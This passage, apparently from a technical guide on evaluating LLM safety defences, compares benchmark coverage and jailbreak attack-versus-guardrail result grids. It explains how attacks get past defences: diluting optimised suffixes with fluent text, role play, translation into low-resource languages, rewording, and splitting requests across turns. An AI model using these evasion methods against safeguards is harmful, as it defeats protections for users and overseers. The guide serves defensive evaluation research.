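A prompt set can be narrow even if it comes from a source that wasn't used to develop the defence. Its prompts might nearly all be about fraud, or all be blunt commands in English. An evaluator has to check topics and wordings separately, because a set can vary in one but not the other.

Surface form here includes variation in how users write when they aren't trying to evade a defence, such as slang, misspellings, questions instead of commands, and other languages. Wordings designed to defeat a defence count as attacks instead.

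### Which topics a prompt set covers

A benchmark's documentation may not make clear which risks it covers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveys 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 66% don't explicitly specify the risks they uncover. Those that do often use incompatible categories. For example, one uses the category "illegal items", while another separates theft from drug use.

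In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) merged the categories of ten earlier datasets into one list of 44 topics. GPT-4 sorted the datasets' prompts by topic, and four of the researchers read the prompts that fitted no topic and revised the list until it needed no more changes. The ten datasets concentrate on hacking, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, and have only about a third as many prompts on self-harm as on fraud. SORRY-Bench instead has ten requests on each topic.

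The balance of topics matters because models comply with some kinds of request far more often than others. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models and found that, on average, the models fulfilled only 9% to 11% of requests involving harassment, sexual crimes or crimes against children. Most models gave legal advice freely, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten requests for it. A set with many harassment requests will therefore make almost any model look safer than a set with many requests for legal advice.

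An overall average can also hide a topic on which the defence fails badly. If a test set has three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm, for example, the self-harm results count only a third as much in the average as the fraud results.

| Topic | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Hacking | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Hate speech | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Weapons | 50 | 1 | 2% |
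| Self-harm | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 500 | 34 | 6.8% |

An average failure rate of 6.8% doesn't show that half the self-harm prompts got through. Giving each topic equal weight raises the average to 11.6%, but that doesn't show it either. Evaluators need to publish the rate for each topic, with enough prompts on each to make it meaningful. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per topic, which is few for this purpose, since a defence that refuses all ten could still have a failure rate of up to 26% on that topic.

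### Mapping benchmarks by meaning

Clustering gives a way to compare topic coverage without first agreeing on a list of categories:

1. Run every prompt through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Compress the lists to two or three numbers each, so that every prompt becomes a point on a map. (This step is optional.)
3. Group the points with k-means. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving.
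4. Read some prompts from each cluster and give it a label.
5. Count how many of each benchmark's prompts fall in each cluster.

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, applied this method to five public sets: Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company Gretel. They calculated that they needed 1,635 prompts from each. They then tried two embedding models, two ways of compressing the numbers and two measures of distance, and compared the results by silhouette score. For one prompt, this score is

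(b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b,

where a is the average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they run into each other. The chosen combination averaged 0.47, which is what a prompt would get if its own cluster were about half as far away as the next one.

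The silhouette score was highest with six clusters, while a second method suggested five. Bennion and colleagues chose six, partly because they expected many categories. GPT-4 then labelled each cluster based on four sample prompts. The labels included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, private information and criminal planning. Gretel's prompts were concentrated in the privacy cluster and WildGuardMix's in the self-harm cluster. The paper shows this with a coloured map rather than a table of counts, so readers can see that the benchmarks differ but not by how much.

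Two numbers would make such maps easier to compare. *RACC* (2026) proposes the first, which is the share of clusters that a test set covers, with clusters computed from a model's internal representations of a reference set. This number shows whether a test set misses clusters, but not how evenly its prompts are spread. For example, a set with 70%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 0% of its prompts in six clusters covers five of them. The second number, which ecologists use to measure species diversity, is 1 ÷ (the sum of the squared shares of prompts in each cluster). In this example it is 1.9, so the set is about as varied as one spread evenly over two clusters.

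Both numbers are only as reliable as the clusters they are based on. An embedding model can group prompts by style as well as meaning, and the Gretel and WildGuardMix prompts are much longer than those in the other three sets, which may also affect the grouping. The compression method, UMAP, can distort distances, so gaps on the map may exaggerate gaps in meaning. A topic that all five benchmarks leave out has no cluster. An even spread is also not necessarily the right target. Bennion and colleagues gave the benchmarks equal weight and acknowledge that this ignores how likely or important each harm is in use. An evaluator who wants to describe ordinary traffic needs prompts that match its mix of topics, while one looking for weak points needs enough prompts on every topic.

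### Putting one request in several forms

Xie and colleagues noticed that AdvBench's harmful prompts are all commands, and rewrote SORRY-Bench's 440 requests in 20 other ways. Half of these are closer to attacks (persuasion, role play and encoding), and the rest are ordinary ways of writing a request. Technical vocabulary raised the rate at which models helped with harmful requests on all eight models tested, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Turning commands into questions lowered the rate on six of them, by up to 13 points. Slang raised GPT-4o's rate by 12 points and lowered Mistral 7B's by 11.

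*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) varied the task and the surrounding text instead of the request's wording. In one version, the model had to choose between a harmful answer and a refusal. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 2% of 1,442 plain requests but failed 66% of the multiple-choice questions. The 66% failure rate is weak evidence of how well the model resists misuse, because the questions already contained the harmful answers.

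The most careful test of wording is by Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They took 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench: 100 each on physical harm, cyber abuse and fraud, and 70 on violent wrongdoing. They wrote each in four new forms before testing any model, so that every model received identical text. Asking the tested models to do the rewriting would have mixed their skill at rephrasing with their safety, and many would have refused. The four forms were:

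- Paraphrase: Google Translate put the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back into English.
- Translation into Chinese.
- Code-switching: a program replaced noun phrases in the English sentence with Chinese ones.
- Indirect framing: DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the request as an indirect or hypothetical question.

Five models answered all 1,850 prompts at temperature zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

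| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Code-switching | Indirect framing | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

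No single form of the requests had the highest rate of harmful answers on every model. The Chinese version had the highest rate on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, the paraphrase on GPT-4o, and the original on Gemini 2.5 Pro. After a correction for multiple tests, only six of the 20 differences from the original were significant. Five were decreases, and the sixth was an increase for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where 24 requests got harmful answers only in Chinese and two only in the original. The tests could detect only fairly lopsided changes, so smaller effects may also be real.

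The last column is higher than the others because different requests failed in different forms. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but a harmful one in another. To test whether chance variation could explain this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original prompts five times each to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. No request went from a safe answer to a harmful one, even though 98% of DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in wording.

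That check accounts for random variation, but not for a judge that makes different mistakes on different forms. A second judge, GPT-4o, disagreed with Claude on 12 of 250 answers, and the published totals imply that Claude alone flagged seven of the 250, or 2.8%. In the worst case, where all such verdicts were false alarms and each fell on a different request, four rewordings could produce about 11 percentage points of spurious new failures. But Claude agreed closely with a human annotator on 185 answers in English, Chinese and mixed text, so most of the effect is probably real.

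The title's claim that single prompts underestimate the problem applies to the last column, which could never be lower than the original rate. On both Gemini models and DeepSeek-V3, the average over the five forms is lower than the original rate, so the original prompts overstated the danger of an average wording but did not show how often at least one rewording would work.

Zhou and colleagues also reworded the safe questions in XSTest, and 6% to 18% of these went from answered to refused, so wording affects both kinds of error. Testing one form chosen at random revealed on average 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five forms, and testing three revealed 85%. These shares come from one group of forms, three of which used the same translation tool, so they don't show that three wordings are enough in general.

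Guardrails are sensitive to wording too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports how often paraphrasing reversed the verdicts of six guardrails. Fewer than 1% of verdicts changed for texts that a guardrail had classified as safe with high confidence, compared with 36% to 75% for texts it had classified as unsafe with high confidence. Several of these percentages are simple fractions, such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that there were few unsafe texts. But if paraphrasing reverses even a third of these unsafe verdicts, users can easily get past the guardrail by accident.

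### Mean, worst-form and all-forms scores

With several forms of each request, an evaluator can summarise the results in at least three ways:

- Mean failure: the share of all prompts, over every request and form, on which the defence fails.
- Worst form: the failure rate on whichever form has the highest.
- All-forms score: the share of requests on which the defence holds in every form. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share that fail in at least one.

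Suppose two defences are each tested on 100 requests, written as commands, as questions and in translation. Defence A fails on the same four requests whether they are commands or questions, and it also fails on all four in translation. Defence B fails 36 times, each time on a different request.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures as commands | 4 | 12 |
| Failures as questions | 4 | 12 |
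| Failures in translation | 25 | 12 |
| Mean failure | 11% | 12% |
| Worst form | 25% | 12% |
| All-forms score | 75% | 64% |

A is better on mean failure and on the all-forms score, and B is better on the worst form. Mean failure suits a claim about users who each ask once, if the evaluator weights the forms by how common they are. The worst form matters to a developer who must protect speakers of every language equally. The all-forms score describes what happens when people reword a refused request and try again. It can only fall as the evaluator adds forms, just as the any-attempt attack success rate can only rise with more attempts, so two all-forms scores are comparable only if they use the same forms.

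In Zhou and colleagues' figures, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash looks safer depends on how failures are counted. Averaged over the five forms of each request, Pro gave harmful answers 10.2% of the time and Flash 13.9%. But Pro gave a harmful answer to at least one form of 27.8% of requests, compared with 20.5% for Flash. Pro's failures depended more on the form of the request than Flash's, which tended to recur on the same requests.

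An evaluator should also state whether "held in every form" means that the model refused or only that it gave no harmful help, because the two can give different results. On the Chinese prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often than on the originals (58.6% against 71.4%) but also gave fewer harmful answers. Many of its answers were evidently neither refusals nor useful help, although the 256-token limit may have cut some off before they became harmful.

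An evaluator who needs only the mean can test each request in one randomly chosen form and test more requests instead, since different forms of the same request tend to fail together. The all-forms score requires testing every request in every form.

### Languages other than English

The largest effects of surface form come from languages with little text on the web. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models on harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten best-represented languages (such as English and Japanese), 78.9% in the middle seven (such as Korean and Hindi), and 43.9% in the last six (including Swahili and Yoruba). Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell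 from 94.5% in the first group to 70.3% in the last, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%.

These are refusal rates, so the prompts that a model didn't refuse include some that it answered with nonsense. SORRY-Bench counts only substantive help, so a model that is weak in a language can look safe. When Xie and colleagues translated their requests into Tamil, Gemma 7B's rate of harmful help rose from 18% to 74% and Mistral 7B's fell from 67% to 18%, which made Mistral look safer than Gemma. Mistral's rate fell because it struggles in Tamil, not because it had become more careful. Harmless questions in the same language would show whether a model can give useful answers at all.

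Aziz and colleagues examined the models' activations to find out why refusals fall in less well-represented languages. A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in well-represented languages still separated them fairly well in the others, but the scores were lower, so fewer harmful prompts reached the level associated with refusal. A detector can miss harmful prompts for the same reason if its threshold was set using English prompts. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

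They also compared steering defences in the six poorly represented languages. On Llama 3.1 8B in Amharic, AdaSteer, adapted with Amharic examples, refused 93.2% of harmful prompts, while their own method refused 32.3%. But AdaSteer also refused 84.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.4% for theirs. A test using only harmful prompts would have made AdaSteer look far better than their method.

The best guardrail in English may be among the worst in another language. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores on English prompts of 93.9% for WildGuard 7B and 76.1% for ShieldGemma 27B. In Arabic, WildGuard scores 17.3% and ShieldGemma 59.8%. The paper promotes its own guardrail, but this gives no obvious reason to favour either of these two. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, also finds that every family of guardrails it tests scores highest in English.

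But defences aren't always strongest in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 1.9 million answers in ten languages and finds that 22 of 61 configurations of closed models were more vulnerable in English than in poorly represented languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report a test of two open models in ten languages, run jointly by government AI safety institutes. Results were mostly a little worse in other languages than in English, but on privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points on one model and 14 on the second. Topic and language interact, so testing topics only in English and languages only on fraud would miss some weak combinations.

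### Whether a reworded request is still the same request

Rewording a harmful request can make it harmless, in which case answering it isn't a failure. Rewording can also make a refusal rate look worse or an attack success rate look better even though the defence hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues' judge compared each new version with the original and rated the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of paraphrases, translations and code-switched prompts, but in only 82% of indirect questions. Some of the apparent safety under indirect framing therefore came from softened requests.

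Counting only versions that kept the request's meaning lowered the share of requests that failed in at least one form from 27.8% to 25.9% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and didn't change it on GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3. If the ratings are right, changed meanings therefore can't explain most of the effect. However, the same judge rated both meaning and harm, so misunderstanding a request could affect both ratings.

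Native speakers are the best check on translations. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* finds that overall translation quality has little relation to the results, but that severe mistranslations explain the extreme ones, as native speakers confirmed. In the institutes' test, native speakers validated the translations and people labelled the answers. The automated judge disagreed with the human labels on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, so an automated comparison between languages could easily have been wrong about differences of 10 points.

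Even an accurate translation may change whether a request is harmful. Vij and colleagues include a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The evaluators judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The poem's copyright had already expired in Canada, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help infringe copyright.

Evaluators can therefore ask speakers of each language, before showing them any answers, whether a version still asks for the same thing in the same detail and is still harmful where the language's users live. A version that fails this check needs a replacement. Deleting it instead gives the defence fewer chances to fail on that request than on the others, which raises the all-forms score even though the defence is no better.

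## Covering different kinds of attack

Jailbreaks are written to get a request past a defence, whereas slang or a translation can do so by accident. Different families of attack use different methods. Every defence reacts to some property of the text it inspects, so it can stop nearly every attack that has that property and miss attacks that lack it. If all the jailbreaks in a prompt set come from one family, the result mostly shows how well the defence stops attacks from that family.

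### What a defence reacts to

A perplexity filter blocks improbable text. It runs the prompt through a language model, which gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N).

If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1/20, the prompt's perplexity is 20. An optimised suffix looks like random characters, so its tokens might have probabilities of about 1/10,000. Appending 20 such tokens to a 20-token request would raise the perplexity from 20 to about 450, and a perplexity filter with a threshold of 200 would block the prompt. A role-play prompt written in ordinary sentences would stay near 20, however harmful the request. Wang and colleagues therefore describe these filters as limited to attacks with unreadable suffixes.

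The filter can miss some of those too. If the same 20-token suffix follows 480 tokens of fluent text, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 26. A windowed filter avoids this by checking a few tokens at a time.

A classifier relies on the features that separated harmful from harmless text in its training data, so it may miss a harmful request that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. An output guardrail can inspect the answer, so it doesn't need to recognise the disguise, but it may miss harmful material in an unusual format. A safety reminder in the system prompt works only if the model follows it rather than the attacker's instructions.

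### Five attacks against single defences

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested each defence against each attack. They used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and allowed 5 to 80 attempts per request, depending on the attack. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, on GPT-3.5.

| Defence | Optimised suffix | Template with suffix | Instructions not to refuse | Request hidden in another task | Rewriting by a language model |
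|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 95 |
| Perplexity filter | 2 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 96 |
| Prompt Guard 2, on prompts | 71 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 96 |
| WildGuard, on prompts | 3 | 0 | 2 | 26 | 72 |
| Safety reminder | 3 | 96 | 69 | 98 | 94 |
| Llama Guard 3, on answers | 17 | 4 | 3 | 97 | 41 |
| WildGuard, on answers | 20 | 12 | 6 | 60 | 35 |

The perplexity filter stopped nearly all the plain suffix attacks and had no useful effect on any others. It missed the template with a suffix, probably because the readable template diluted the suffix's effect on perplexity. Luo and Han put both suffix attacks in the same family, so an evaluator who tested one attack per family could have concluded that the filter works on this family or that it is useless against it, depending on which attack they picked. Testing two or more attacks per family, differing in features such as length, would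 reveal such differences.

WildGuard's results depend on whether it checks prompts or answers. On prompts, it did better against requests hidden in another task (26% versus 60%), and on answers it did better against rewritten requests (35% versus 72%). The same was true on Vicuna, the other model tested. A developer can't use a test on prompts to infer how a guardrail will perform on answers, even if the attacks stay the same.

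### Averages and worst cells

Luo and Han summarise each defence by its average percentage reduction in ASR over the five attacks, on both models. They also tested combinations, in which any one guardrail can block the exchange. Two combinations had the same average reduction, 86.7%, but very different weaknesses. In the last two columns of this table, the first figure is the ASR on Vicuna and the second is that on GPT-3.5.

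| Combination | Average reduction | Hidden in another task | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on prompts | 86.7% | 9%, 10% | 43%, 57% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on answers | 86.7% | 53%, 51% | 4%, 2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on prompts, then Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on answers | 94.6% | 20%, 16% | 4%, 4% |
| As above, with a safety reminder, and GuardReasoner on answers | 97.4% | 5%, 6% | 5%, 7% |

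Combining guardrails helps most when they miss different requests. On GPT-3.5, the two prompt guardrails in the third row let through 50% of rewritten requests when used alone, and the two answer guardrails let through 9%. If their failures were independent, about 4.7% (50 × 9 ÷ 95) would get past both, and the measured figure was 4%. For requests hidden in another task, the same calculation gives 12%, but the measured ASR was 16%. On Vicuna it gives 11%, but the measured ASR was 20%, no better than with the prompt guardrails alone. Many of the hidden requests that got past the prompt guardrails evidently got past the answer guardrails too.

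Differences of a few points in this grid mean little. The two prompt guardrails alone stopped every attempt with the template and suffix on both models, but the ASR rose to 3% when Luo and Han added the answer guardrails. Adding a guardrail that can only block prompts or answers can't let more attacks through, so the rise must come from something else, such as variation between runs or judge errors.

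The average reduction can also hide a bad failure because it gives small and large ASRs equal weight. Luo and Han repeated part of the study on two newer models, with 200 HarmBench requests. On GPT-5.4 mini, the combination in the first row had an average reduction of 90.4% and the one in the third row had 92.3%, but their ASRs on their worst attacks were 21.5% and 1%. The third row's average was lowered by the plain suffix attack, where the ASR fell from 2% to 0.5%. This counts as a 75% reduction, although it is a difference of only three requests. The first row's ASR on rewritten requests fell from 52% to 21.5%, a difference of 61 requests, which counts as a 59% reduction.

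An evaluator should therefore publish the whole grid and identify the worst cell. But the highest of many noisy ASRs is likely to be an overestimate. If a defence's true ASR is 5% against each of ten attacks and the evaluator tests 100 requests on each, the highest measured ASR will be between 8% and 9% on average. Running that attack again on new requests removes this bias.

The average over five attacks also poorly predicts the result of a sixth. The combination in the first row had ASRs of 0%, 3%, 0%, 10% and 57% on GPT-3.5, with a mean of 14%. If each attack is treated as one observation, the standard error of that mean is 11 points. A grid with more attacks, such as the 22 in *AlcaTRAz*, would give a more precise average.

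### What the grid leaves out

Luo and Han tested only some of the 285 possible pairs of the 19 attacks and 15 defences mentioned in the abstract of *CASCADE*. They ran the 19 attacks on six models without added defences and kept the five attacks shown in the table. Separately, they measured how much each defence lowered the quality of ordinary answers, and dropped four defences before testing them against any attack. One of the four was the windowed perplexity filter, which might have caught the suffix that the ordinary filter missed.

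The choice of attacks also left gaps. Luo and Han excluded role play with a fixed persona because it hardly worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, but they then tested the defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where one persona attack had succeeded on 99% and 64% of requests. They also excluded an attack that translates the request into other languages because another attack in its group had a higher average success rate, even though translation had worked on every request with Vicuna and 95% with GPT-3.5. The grid therefore doesn't show whether WildGuard, which did badly in Arabic in the *OpenGuardrails* results, would stop translated requests.

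Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing attacks for their strength against undefended models may miss those that work against a particular defence. Evaluators would choose an attack with an ASR of 90% without a defence and 0% with one over an attack with an ASR of 40% on every system. A small pilot of all the attacks against every defence, with perhaps ten requests per pair, would catch the worst omissions with modest effort.

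### What "no best defence" rests on

Several comparisons conclude that no defence is best overall, but they mean different things by it. In *CASCADE*, the claim is partly that the best defence depends on the attack. Among single guardrails that check prompts, WildGuard was best or within a few points of the best in almost every column. It trailed most on rewritten requests to GPT-3.5, where it let through 72% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard let through 64%. The evidence for the claim is much stronger when the comparison includes guardrails that check answers. WildGuard on prompts beat Llama Guard on answers by 71 points for requests hidden in another task, but lost to it by 31 points for rewritten requests.

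The largest grid is in *PANDAGUARD*, by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They implemented 12 defences and evaluated nine, with 19 attacks and 49 models, so a full grid has 8,379 combinations of attack, defence and model. They conclude that "no single defense is optimal across all dimensions". These dimensions include the amount of computing required as well as safety, so a defence could have the lowest ASR against all 19 attacks and still not be optimal because it is slow.

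Two other choices affect the ASRs in that study. An attack succeeded only if the judge gave the answer 10 out of 10, so partly useful answers counted as failures. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the prompts for every attack that needed a helper model. Using the same helper makes the comparison between these attacks fairer, but a low ASR may reflect the weakness of such a small model.

Wang and colleagues used nine attacks and, according to Luo and Han, nine guardrails. They also consider delay, memory and false alarms, so the lack of a winner may again come from trade-offs outside security. Six of the attacks start from JailbreakBench's 100 requests, but the other three use different sets: 1,000 role-play jailbreaks collected from the web, 315 prompts for the translated attack and 600 for one multi-turn attack. Comparing two guardrails on one attack is fair, since both face the same prompts. But if a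 guardrail does worse on role play than on suffixes, the different requests could be the reason.

JailbreakRadar, the comparison by Chu and colleagues that supplied the 160 questionable prompts discussed earlier, gives a simpler reason to doubt that any defence is complete. One guardrail it tested cut the success rates of most attacks, but not all, to nearly zero. The guardrail therefore does not stop every known jailbreak, though it could still be the best available.

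Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks, five defences and four judges, and argue that ASR alone is too narrow a basis for any ranking. An attack may have a high ASR in one run but not in the next, and two attacks with similar ASRs may exploit different weaknesses. They use three metrics for defences and seven for attacks. The more metrics a study uses, the less likely one defence is to come first on all of them, so a finding of "no best defence" is less surprising. It is more useful for a developer to know which defence has the lowest ASR on the relevant attacks within a fixed limit on delay and over-refusal.

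### Planned coverage in the MLCommons benchmark

Evaluators need a list of attack families before they can cover them all, and researchers disagree on what that list should be. Xu and colleagues sort 34 attacks into seven families, three of which contain 23 of the attacks. A random selection from the literature would have the same imbalance. Xu and colleagues also classify the rewriting attack from Luo and Han's grid as a human-designed strategy, whereas Luo and Han group it with attacks that a language model generates. The same prompt set could therefore cover a family under one scheme and miss it under the other.

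*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) draws its attacks from a taxonomy with written rules. MLCommons is an industry and research consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Its taxonomy sorts single-turn jailbreaks by how they work into four families, eight categories and 17 narrower mechanisms, and assigns each attack to its dominant mechanism. Version 1.0 has 12 attacks, with at least one from each category. The evaluators had to exclude one attack because the judge couldn't score the responses to it properly. It was the only attack in its category (misleading framing of the content), so the results cover seven categories.

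The benchmark also fixes the topics. It uses 11 of the 12 hazard categories from AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, and omits specialised advice, where a missing disclaimer is enough to break the rules. The evaluators chose 24 requests for each hazard in three steps:

1. They ran about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts on 12 models and kept those to which at least two models gave an answer that the judge considered unsafe.
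2. For each hazard, they ranked the remaining prompts by how many models answered safely and kept the top 75.
3. Two people picked 24 of the 75, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to turn into jailbreaks.

This procedure finds requests that most but not all models refuse, so an attack can still increase the number of unsafe responses. It also excludes any request that all 12 models handled safely, so the results can't show whether jailbreaks overcome the firmest refusals. The 24 requests are also not a random sample of the requests within their hazard.

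Each of eight open-weight models received the 264 requests both unaltered and as jailbreaks. An ensemble of language models judged every answer, giving it one mark from 0 to 2 for treating the harmful act as acceptable and another for giving practical help with it. An answer is unsafe if either mark is 2, except that for privacy and sexual content only the mark for practical help counts. The main measure is the resilience gap, which is the share of safe answers to the unaltered requests minus the share under attack. Each model also gets a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent", based mostly on how its rate of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference model.

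Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. This average is misleading because the three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall figure weights the eight models equally, the five larger ones had a mean gap of about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on plain requests.

Results also varied by attack and hazard. Role play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text produced unsafe answers between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, hardly more often than the plain requests did. Violent crime had the largest gap of any hazard, with unsafe answers rising from 1.56% to 16.67%. The size of that gap is uncertain because the lower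 figure represents only three unsafe answers out of 192.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps. A model may fail to understand an encoded request, the judge may fail to understand the answer, or the model may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. An evaluator could test the last explanation by applying the same attacks to harmless requests. A model that refuses those too has learned to recognise the form of the attack, which protects against known attacks but may not help with new ones.

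The judge's published error rates are hard to reconcile with these results. On answers labelled by people, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, even if all were safe. It flagged 18.65% under attack, so its false alarm rate on the benchmark must have been much lower. The labelled set used only 15 requests and a different group of models, which may explain the discrepancy. Readers can't use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

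The grades partly cancel errors that affect all models equally, but they don't remove errors that depend on a model's style or the attack. The "Excellent" grade requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, so a perfectly safe model could miss it because of a few false alarms.

MLCommons publishes results by model, by hazard and by attack category, but doesn't break down each model's results by hazard or attack category. It says this is because of the danger of misuse and the judge's errors. Outsiders therefore can't find where any given model performs worst. MLCommons also keeps the attack prompts secret so that developers can't train on them, although this means only authorised reviewers can check the benchmark in detail.

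Version 0.5 of the benchmark, from October 2025, introduced the comparison between plain requests and jailbreaks. Version 0.7, from February 2026, added the taxonomy but wasn't a benchmark release. Version 1.0 added rules for choosing requests and models, the two-part marking scheme and tests of the judge against human labels. Its gap between plain requests and jailbreaks is 7.57 points, much smaller than the 19.8 points reported for text models in version 0.5. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Testing the same models on some of the same requests and attacks in both versions would have made a comparison possible.

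### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to all these grids is that a determined attacker can work out what the defence reacts to and write a prompt that lacks it. One new attack may be enough to defeat the defence, however many families the fixed test set covers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve defences that had been published with strong results.

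An attacker who uses only existing attacks can succeed more often than the average ASR in a grid of results suggests. With Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard checking prompts for GPT-3.5, the mean ASR over Luo and Han's five attacks was 14%. An attacker who tried all five on every request would succeed on at least 57% of them, the ASR of the best attack, and at most 70%, the sum of the five ASRs.

An attack's name can make a fixed test look adaptive. Luo and Han call the template with a suffix "Adaptive", after the paper that introduced it. Its designers tuned it to their targets, but Luo and Han copied a finished template and suffix from the designers' code. Prompt Guard 2 stopped it every time, which shows that it detects one published prompt pattern but not that it can withstand an attacker who tunes the pattern against it.

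Defenders of fixed sets reply that adaptive tests measure something different and have two problems. Their results depend on the attackers' skill and persistence, so if one team fails to break defence A and another breaks defence B, the difference may be due more to the teams than to the defences. Luo and Han also point out that attacks selected against particular defences could look cherry-picked. A fixed set avoids both problems because every defence is tested on the same prompts.

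This is a good argument for keeping fixed sets, but not for using them to claim that a defence is robust. A high ASR on a fixed set shows that public attacks can break the defence, but a low ASR is not strong evidence of robustness. In an adaptive test, a high ASR shows that an attacker with the stated access and budget can break the defence. A low ASR in an adaptive test supports a claim of robustness against attackers of similar ability, provided that the attackers in the test made a serious attempt and could break the same model without the defence.

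The two kinds of test also work well in sequence. An evaluator can use the fixed grid to find where a defence is weakest and start the adaptive attack there. For Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on prompts, the attack would start with rewritten requests. If the fixed grid shows no weakness, the evaluator can start from what the defence inspects, for example by testing a perplexity filter with fluent text. The evaluator can then add the adaptive prompts to the fixed set for later versions, but their ASR belongs in a separate column, because they were tuned to break this defence and would make any other defence look better by comparison.

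## Varying the length of prompts and conversations

Most benchmark prompts are a paragraph or two long, but users also give models contracts, code and whole books, and hold conversations with hundreds of messages. A defence that blocks a harmful request sent alone may fail when the same request follows 50 pages of harmless text.

Bennion and colleagues measured the length of prompts in five public sets, after removing outliers. The median prompt in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate has between 55 and 136 characters, which is a sentence or two. In WildGuardMix and Gretel's set, it has more than 700, a long paragraph. Across all five sets, the median is 157 characters, but a minority of long prompts raises the mean to 454. If a guardrail does worse on WildGuardMix than on BeaverTails, the reason could as easily be the length of the prompts as their topics or source.

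Even the prompts in WildGuardMix are short compared with the inputs current models accept. At roughly four characters per token, 700 characters of English text is about 175 tokens. Some of the experiments described here use inputs of 65,536 tokens or more, which is over 370 times as long.

### Four kinds of length

A prompt or conversation can be long in several ways:

- The request is long. For example, a request for help with fraud may specify the victim, the bank and the cover story.
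- The attack text is long. An optimised suffix may have 5 tokens or 120.
- Harmless text surrounds the request, as when somebody places it in the middle of a report.
- The conversation has many turns, and the request arrives at the end or in pieces.

A longer request can make the harm more obvious or hide it among details, so the effect of length is hard to predict. A longer suffix gives the attacker's search more tokens to vary, which tends to make the attack stronger. Over many turns, an attacker can split a request into parts that each look harmless, and a guardrail that checks one message at a time may not flag any of them.

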